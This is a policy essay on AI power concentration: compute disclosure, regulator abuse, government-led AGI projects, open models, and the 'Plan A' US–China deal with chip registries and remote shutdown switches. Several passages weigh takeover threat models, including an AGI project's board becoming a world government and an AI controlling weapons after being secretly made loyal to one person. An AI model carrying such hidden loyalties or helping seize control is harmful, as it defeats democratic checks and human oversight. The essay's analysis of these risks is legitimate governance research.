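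Building fast is efficient only if the developer also pays for the harm it may cause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against using lawsuits to make developers pay for harm to others, but accepts that they must bear a meaningful share of these costs. Suppose that releasing a model a month early earns its developer $100 million but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of $200 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $200 million, so the release is a net loss for society even though the developer profits if it doesn't have to pay for the damage.

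Losing competition also costs money. If customers spent $100 billion a year on AI and a company with no rivals charged them 10% more, they would pay an extra $10 billion a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on disclosure and audits, the $50 million would be worth spending if it lowered the chance of that outcome by at least half a percentage point. Holding up $500 billion of data centres for six months would cost about $25 billion in lost returns, more than two years of the overcharge. These figures are invented and leave out the political effects of concentration, which may matter far more than prices. They do suggest that cheap reporting is easy to justify even if it has only a small chance of helping, and that long delays are harder to justify.

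### Scale, and whether fewer developers would be more careful

Disclosure doesn't break up companies, so economies of scale are lost only if an authority later does so. If it split a cluster that could finish a training run in 29 days between two owners, each half would need 58 days for the same run. The owners might also both spend money training similar models. They could avoid some of the loss by taking turns renting the whole cluster, but each would then be sharing it with a competitor. Separating Google's data centres from Google DeepMind would lose less scale because every cluster would stay intact, though the two businesses might find it harder to plan chips and models together.

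Some people favour having fewer developers because they think fewer developers would race less and so take more care. A developer that spends two months on extra safety tests loses first place if a competitor is one month behind, but loses only two months of extra income if it has no competitor. The insiders Daniel Kokotajlo polled expected a leader to give up just a third of a three-month lead for safety, which suggests a developer with a longer lead would take more time.

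But pressure to race depends on how close the competitors are as well as how many there are. Two evenly matched developers might race harder than six with a clear leader. If all the American developers merged, they would still be competing with China, and their government might press them to hurry. The merged company would also have fewer reasons to be careful, because dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go and no rival would be testing its claims. Even if the merger made AI accidents less likely, it would give one company the power that competition had kept divided.

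A common rule could reduce racing between developers without a merger. If every developer had to spend a month on tests, none would fall behind the others by testing. Each would need to know that the others were complying, so the rule would require more visibility. Governments would also have to agree on the rule for it to work across borders.

### How much secrecy do companies need?

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data they use to train publicly available models. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also claimed the law violated its constitutional rights, including freedom of speech, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

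In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he found xAI's claim that the law took its property too abstract. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. The case had reached an appeals court by July, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief argued that such laws can break up large companies' monopoly on information about how their systems work.

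Hattingh notes in a legal commentary that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of xAI's main competitors, had already published their summaries. Both companies evidently thought they could comply without revealing anything vital. They may have managed this by keeping the summaries vague, in which case the public didn't learn much.

Totals, such as the number of chips a company controls, are less sensitive than training methods, but more detailed figures could do harm. Warner's data-centre bill would make each site's backup power public, which might help a saboteur work out how long the site could run after an attack on the grid. Air-quality permits in the United States already reveal much of this information. Detailed expansion plans could also help the few largest cloud companies avoid competing, because each could see that the others were limiting expansion and keep its own prices high.

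### Designs that lower the cost

A regulator could collect sensitive figures without publishing them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would make developers disclose how far AI had automated their research, both every quarter and after any material change. The government would keep the filings confidential, publish an aggregate report once a year, and order an examination when it had cause. This would protect secrets reasonably well, but it would also give the government information that the public lacked. Customers, journalists and investors couldn't act on the figures, and nobody outside would know if the regulator ignored a warning.

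When there are few companies, publishing only totals can reveal more than a regulator intends. If the regulator published a combined figure for two companies, each could subtract its own and learn the other's. The regulator could instead publish the largest company's share of national compute without naming the company. The public would then learn, for example, that the share had risen from 25% to 40%, but couldn't be sure which company to question.

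Delaying publication protects a company's current plans but makes the figures out of date. OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a figure published a year late would be a quarter of the company's compute at the time of publication, while one published three months late would be about 70%.

Regulators could, for very little money, use records that companies already produce, such as accounts, lease schedules, electricity bills and, for listed companies, SEC filings. Auditors have experience of checking these records. But the records use definitions that accountants and utilities chose for their own purposes. An electricity bill doesn't show which chips a site uses, and a company's accounts may not separate compute for customers from compute for its own businesses. Adding one or two lines to an existing form would solve some of these problems more cheaply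 than a new reporting system.

An auditor could check whether a company had followed a rule and report only yes or no, without disclosing the company's data. Brundage and colleagues describe two ways to protect that data. One is a "clean room", already common in mergers, where a few approved people examine documents that they can't take away. The other is confidential computing, which runs an agreed test inside a protected part of a chip. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

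An audit that gives only a yes-or-no answer works better for enforcing a clear limit than for noticing a new kind of economic control, partly because it hides trends. If the rule were that no company may keep more than 40% of its compute for internal use, a company that went from 5% to 39% would pass every audit. The auditor would also miss any problem that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

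AI may make compliance cheaper by preparing reports and running tests. O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers", which would bring a rule into force only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. This would especially help small companies, because it lowers the fixed cost of compliance. Waiting is risky for rules about economic power, though, because AI that can run a compliance department can probably run much of the rest of a company too. Reports on total compute are cheap enough to require before then, and a legislature could apply the trigger only to more expensive duties, such as continuous audits.

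## Could oversight itself concentrate power?

A regulator that audited every large cluster would know which AI companies were growing, which were struggling and who rented compute from whom. If it could also order a cluster to stop, it could seriously harm a company without fining it or taking it to court. If developers' compute kept growing fourfold a year, as OpenAI's recently did, an extra six months of waiting for inspectors to clear its new data centres would leave a developer with half the compute of an otherwise identical rival. A president could reward a friendly company just by having officials inspect its competitors slowly.

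Favouritism may be the mildest abuse. People ask AI for advice about their health, their businesses and their political campaigns, so a government that could read what passes through the data centres would learn a lot about its opponents. A government that could shut down every large cluster could threaten to do so unless the owners handed over their AI systems. It could then use them to run its ministries, police and army with few of the people who might refuse an order.

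The state may also be a likelier source of danger than companies. In nonplus's estimates, most of the chance of a tiny group controlling the future came from routes that involve a head of government, and only about a third from routes that involve only company leaders. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the UK government, argues that state machinery has enabled more of history's horrors than commerce has. In a passage quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, he says that moving power from companies to the state only changes "the actor who gets the reins".

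80,000 Hours also warns that checks on one actor can strengthen another, and that warnings about power grabs could lead people to seize power because they expect others to. It suggests favouring measures that are hard for a power-seeker to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits for hidden loyalties. A list of who owns how many chips meets this standard because it would do little for a would-be dictator, who would gain far more from access to people's conversations or a switch that stopped other people's chips.

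The US government already has some of these powers, as it showed when it took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. In its voluntary testing programme, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. This matters less while companies can decline to take part, but if the programme were compulsory, the director could burden one company and spare another without explaining why.

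### The case for a government-led project

Some researchers would give governments a larger role despite these dangers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, becomes a world government without anyone planning it. The project would have to decide whom its AI obeys, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. If an intelligence explosion followed, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy and disarm other countries before anyone could stop it. Forethought says nobody can rule this out, though it holds its conclusions weakly and hasn't weighed every other consideration.

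In that situation, much would depend on who sat on the board. Corporate governance was not designed to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them. Even if the rules held, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects that once a government saw what was happening, it would seize a private project hastily and without allies. Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to be in charge from the start.

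The coalition's members would have to renegotiate its rules after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did, because AI could later help people design better ones. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, with more for large countries. With one vote per person, a country could take over the coalition by creating citizens, since AI might make it possible to create digital people or raise children with robots. A country of 20 million that doubled its population every year would overtake one of 330 million in just over four years. With one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

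Forethought would exclude autocracies from governing the project but offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the models or attack. It argues that going from one ruler to representing 100 million people is a much bigger step than going from there to representing everyone on Earth. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

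The proposal's weak point is that no higher authority could restrain the coalition. Forethought thinks a company is the least likely candidate to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. Other countries could restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would be harder to threaten, so its members would have to restrain one another. That might fail if one member owned nearly all the data centres, since the others could outvote it but not force it to comply. A board with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might also refuse to renegotiate when its term ended.

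*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized powers form a partnership to build frontier models. This would create another centre of power, so the partners would not have to rely on votes inside an American-led project. But the blueprint estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. The partners would have to build much more computing capacity before the United States and China needed to listen to them.

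### The case for open models

Supporters of open-weight models would put AI beyond the reach of any overseer. A government can order a company to withdraw a model or report its users, but neither is easy once people have the model on their own machines. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of an international plan to slow AI, points out that open models benefit more than the few people who run them at home. A mid-sized business can run one on servers it controls, and customers can choose a provider that competes on privacy.

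The critique compares open models with strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it. If enough ordinary people encrypt their messages, a government can't treat encryption as a sign of guilt, and anyone who later has reason to fear the government can start using it. One of the critique's readers was unsure that this works when very few people use the private option. That doubt is fair, because the protection depends on open models being common, or at least easy to switch to.

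Open models don't protect people from misuse by one another. A developer can't withdraw a released model or stop someone from training away its refusal to help with a weapon. Companies may also stop giving their models away if a leading one costs $10 billion in 2030. The latest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and most are Chinese, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The freedom of people everywhere could then depend on a few Chinese companies continuing to release models and their government continuing to allow it. Open models also don't spread compute, so a state with a million chips could run far more copies than its citizens could.

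### The case for a balance

Dean Ball favours a middle course between concentrating power and dispersing it completely. He takes his model from the American founders, who borrowed their metaphors from Newton's physics. A solar system is only partly decentralised, because moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun. The founders expected people and institutions to seek power, and tried to set their ambitions against one another. Ball accepts that a small category of serious risks needs collective action, but wants that action to be as narrow and modest as possible. He would also protect people's autonomy in using AI, even if that meant somewhat less security and economic growth.

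This position doesn't depend on choosing the right actor to trust, which fits the evidence that nobody knows which one is most dangerous. But it assumes that the centres of power stay roughly equal. If a lead of a few months became decisive, a balance that had looked healthy could disappear within a year. The centres could also stop checking each other if, for example, a president and the heads of three AI companies decided they would gain more by sharing power than by competing for it. A balance among them would then do little for anyone else. Ball doesn't explain how to prevent this.

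### What Plan A would monitor

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, is an unusually detailed proposal for slowing AI down without giving one government control of it. The group, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo that also wrote *AI 2027*, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the release in July, summarises the method as slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

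Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones, mostly through sales records and the size of large data centres. They would then move the chips into licensed data centres that each side could inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them. The deal therefore has to achieve its aims within that time.

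The rules for chips would work as follows:

- Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and a buyer would need permission to resell.
- Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack.
- Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed.
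- Chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt them.

The last rule supports what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes how the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. If China detected a breach, it could stop those chips, but it would lose its own as well. The threat is meant to replace trust, much as nuclear deterrence does.

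Alexander thinks people exaggerate how oppressive the chip rules would be. He compares them to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, submit to inspection and record their sales. These rules annoy doctors and patients but haven't produced a police state. He also notes that the US government introduced some similar requirements in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, and that hardly anyone objected. The comparison is persuasive for a registry of chips, but much less so for a switch that lets a foreign government turn off a large part of the economy, or for monitoring what people say to AI.

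### How Plan A tries to keep power divided

Plan A would give the information to the public as well as to governments. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of its supplements, proposes "total research transparency", which would make almost all algorithms, experiments and training runs public immediately. The main purpose is to help governments and companies make better decisions, and the second is to make it harder for them to abuse their power. If a regulator banned a training method, anybody could examine the evidence. However, most of the training data would stay in a closed database that only AI systems could check in full.

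Publishing the algorithms would also help competitors catch up. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time, and countries that joined would receive a share of the compute. The project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Five developers, all American, met that standard at the end of 2025.

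The plan limits economic growth for the same reason. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of 1.25 each year and be about nine times as large after ten years. The two countries would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that both could monitor. Other countries would have access to the benefits but, as Alexander puts it, would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting" observers. Power would be less concentrated than in a race that one company wins, but two governments would still make most of the important decisions.

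By about 2040, once researchers were very confident that AI systems could be trusted, the systems would get the final say over weapons. Elected leaders would still decide ordinary policy, but an AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to help a president carry out a coup. This would be a strong safeguard if it worked, but if somebody had secretly made the AI loyal to one person, its control of the weapons would complete that person's coup.

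In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra agrees that full transparency would make secret loyalties harder to hide, but says it would be hard to achieve and thinks third-party audits are more likely. A co-author of the plan has said that it could work with less transparency. Requiring less makes the plan easier to negotiate, but transparency is also one of the main things meant to restrain the governments in charge.

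### Who would settle disagreements?

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how the US and China could destroy each other's compute, but barely explains how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators approve it but American regulators don't, so the US president calls Xi Jinping, and they threaten and bargain until Xi gives way. The general rule for banning a method is that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", must consider it unsafe.

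The critic argued that a real agreement would leave less room for threats, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure is meant to do. Kokotajlo replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the current situation. The critic still objected that a country that relied less on chips could shut down everyone's compute to gain an advantage, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic added that nuclear deterrence is clearer because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would argue about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

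This gap also matters for power within each country. If two leaders settle disputes by telephone, their legislatures and courts have little say in some of the most important decisions in the economy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that American authority over AI is divided, since companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts protect property and states influence energy supply. These divisions would make the deal hard to carry out. A president who removed them to make it work would also remove many of the existing checks on the presidency.

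The critic also doubts that China would want such an invasive deal. American models have a lead of perhaps eight months, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots and much else, and may not think it is losing. Kokotajlo accepted that this would give China less reason to agree, but said the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because whoever is falling behind has the most to gain from one.

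Tom Davidson argues in the *dry tinder* article that Plan A could create a new danger if the deal collapses. The plan slows algorithmic progress but lets the stock of chips grow, so the countries would have an enormous amount of compute ready for an intelligence explosion. A shortage of compute might otherwise have prevented a fast one. Whoever controlled the data centres when the deal collapsed, possibly a single head of state, would have an extraordinary advantage.

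### Who could read the conversations?

The critique's most serious objection is about surveillance. To verify what the chips are doing, inspectors would use optical taps that give governments physical access to readable data from AI systems. The plan expects almost everything in the economy to run on those systems. It does provide for "zero data retention", where a company keeps no record of what users ask, but according to the critique it sets these worldwide limits:

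| Treatment of users' data | Maximum compute, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero retention for consumers | 100,000 |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention | 100 million |
| No promise of zero retention | 100 billion |

If all the limits were reached, the strictest protection would cover about a millionth of the compute. The critic adds that elaborate arrangements would stop either country from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable would stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

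Defenders of the plan reply that privacy is already poor. Alexander mentions a mass shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. Months earlier, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report the attacker's ChatGPT conversations to the police. In their response to Krier, the plan's authors argue that the US government can already see what happens in data centres, and that a president can commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act. The taps would give the public and other countries some of the information that Washington can already get.

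However, a government that wants someone's conversations today usually has to demand them from a company, which can refuse and go to court, and whose employees may talk. A tap would remove that step. One reader of the authors' response observed that a president who commandeers a company also loses political support, and that the courts might block the move. The authors concede that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than at present, and that this is a real drawback for anyone who expects governments to behave badly.

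Kokotajlo also told the critic that the plan would still work reasonably well if it allowed far more private use of AI and didn't ban new open-weight models. If so, the plan's supporters could drop the most intrusive parts and keep most of the benefit. He acknowledged that open models would probably let terrorists engineer a pandemic eventually, but thought society's defences might be good enough by then.

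Another reader of the critique argued more generally that every plan to divide power has a nearly identical version in which the governments carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that they would always prefer that version. Alexander similarly concedes that a government could adopt the ban on open models without the duty to publish algorithms. Kokotajlo answered that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much better than one dictator. That is true, but it doesn't show that the governments would choose the version he prefers.

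Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept a similar tradeoff in their proposal for a US–China agreement, which would halt dangerous AI research more strictly. They acknowledge that the agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but judge the danger smaller than if AI development continues as it is. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone will accept much more government power than someone who mainly fears governments, so a better design can't settle all of this dispute.

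### Safeguards on the overseer

A disclosure regime for one country's largest companies would need much less power than Plan A, and legislators could limit that power in several ways:

| Safeguard | Abuse it would make harder | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports go to several branches of government or countries | Hiding a finding that embarrasses an ally | Control all the recipients, or collude with them |
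| A judge approves intrusive checks | Searching customers' data or a rival's secrets without cause | Declare an emergency, or appoint compliant judges |
| The public sees total figures | Quietly building up compute for the state or a favoured company | Classify some clusters |
| Oversight covers only very large clusters | Harassing small companies and people with their own machines | Lower the threshold |
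| Powers expire unless the legislature renews them | Making emergency powers permanent | Get routine renewals |
| Data centres are spread across democracies | Seizing most of the compute at once | Stop the chips remotely |

Sending reports to several readers is probably the best protection against favouritism. If a competition authority, a committee of the legislature and an allied government all received the same figures, officials could not easily ignore one company's growth. 80,000 Hours suggests that Congress and auditors should also have access to the most capable AI systems when general release would be unsafe. The legislature could then analyse the executive's claims with equally good tools. Separating the office that writes a standard from the one that applies it would fix the fault that the Federation of American Scientists found in the current programme.

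The public totals should include the government's own clusters. Otherwise a state could take over a company's chips, and the published figures would show only a drop in private concentration. Military clusters would be the hardest to include, but a government could publish one yearly total for all of them without revealing their locations or purposes.

Exempting small computing facilities and home computers from inspection would do little to weaken oversight, since Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. But the exemption wouldn't protect most people's conversations with AI, because the AI they use runs in very large data centres that officials could still inspect. The law would also have to forbid inspectors to read users' data unless a judge approved it in a particular case. Inspectors can use bills and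 job records to find out how much compute a company keeps for itself, without reading users' conversations.

Courts can help correct bad regulation only where judges are independent. Plan A suggests courts as a "backstop" for bad regulation. Krier mocks this as a reinvention of judicial review, and he doubts that the public could ever see what Chinese regulators were doing and why. Friedman thinks the Chinese state is good at directing companies and building infrastructure, but poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure. An agreement with China would therefore need protections that don't depend on Chinese courts.

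Expiry dates are most useful for powers that a government acquires in a crisis. A permanent duty to report chip ownership is fairly harmless, but a power to halt computing clusters should probably lapse after a year or two. The date has to come while the legislature can still refuse to renew the power. If an official could use a five-year power to automate the police within three years, a vote against renewal might have little effect.

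Spreading data centres across countries would help protect against one government seizing most of the world's AI compute. A government that controlled 75% of it would have three times as much as everyone else combined, while one that controlled 40% would have only two-thirds as much as everyone else. This protection works only if the chips abroad can run without the seizing government's permission. A shutdown switch that either of two governments can use alone, as in Plan A, lets each cripple the other, while a switch that needs both lets each block a shutdown to protect its own cheating. If any three of five governments could together halt a cluster, no single government could shut down an opponent or shield a friend, though three could still conspire against the other two.
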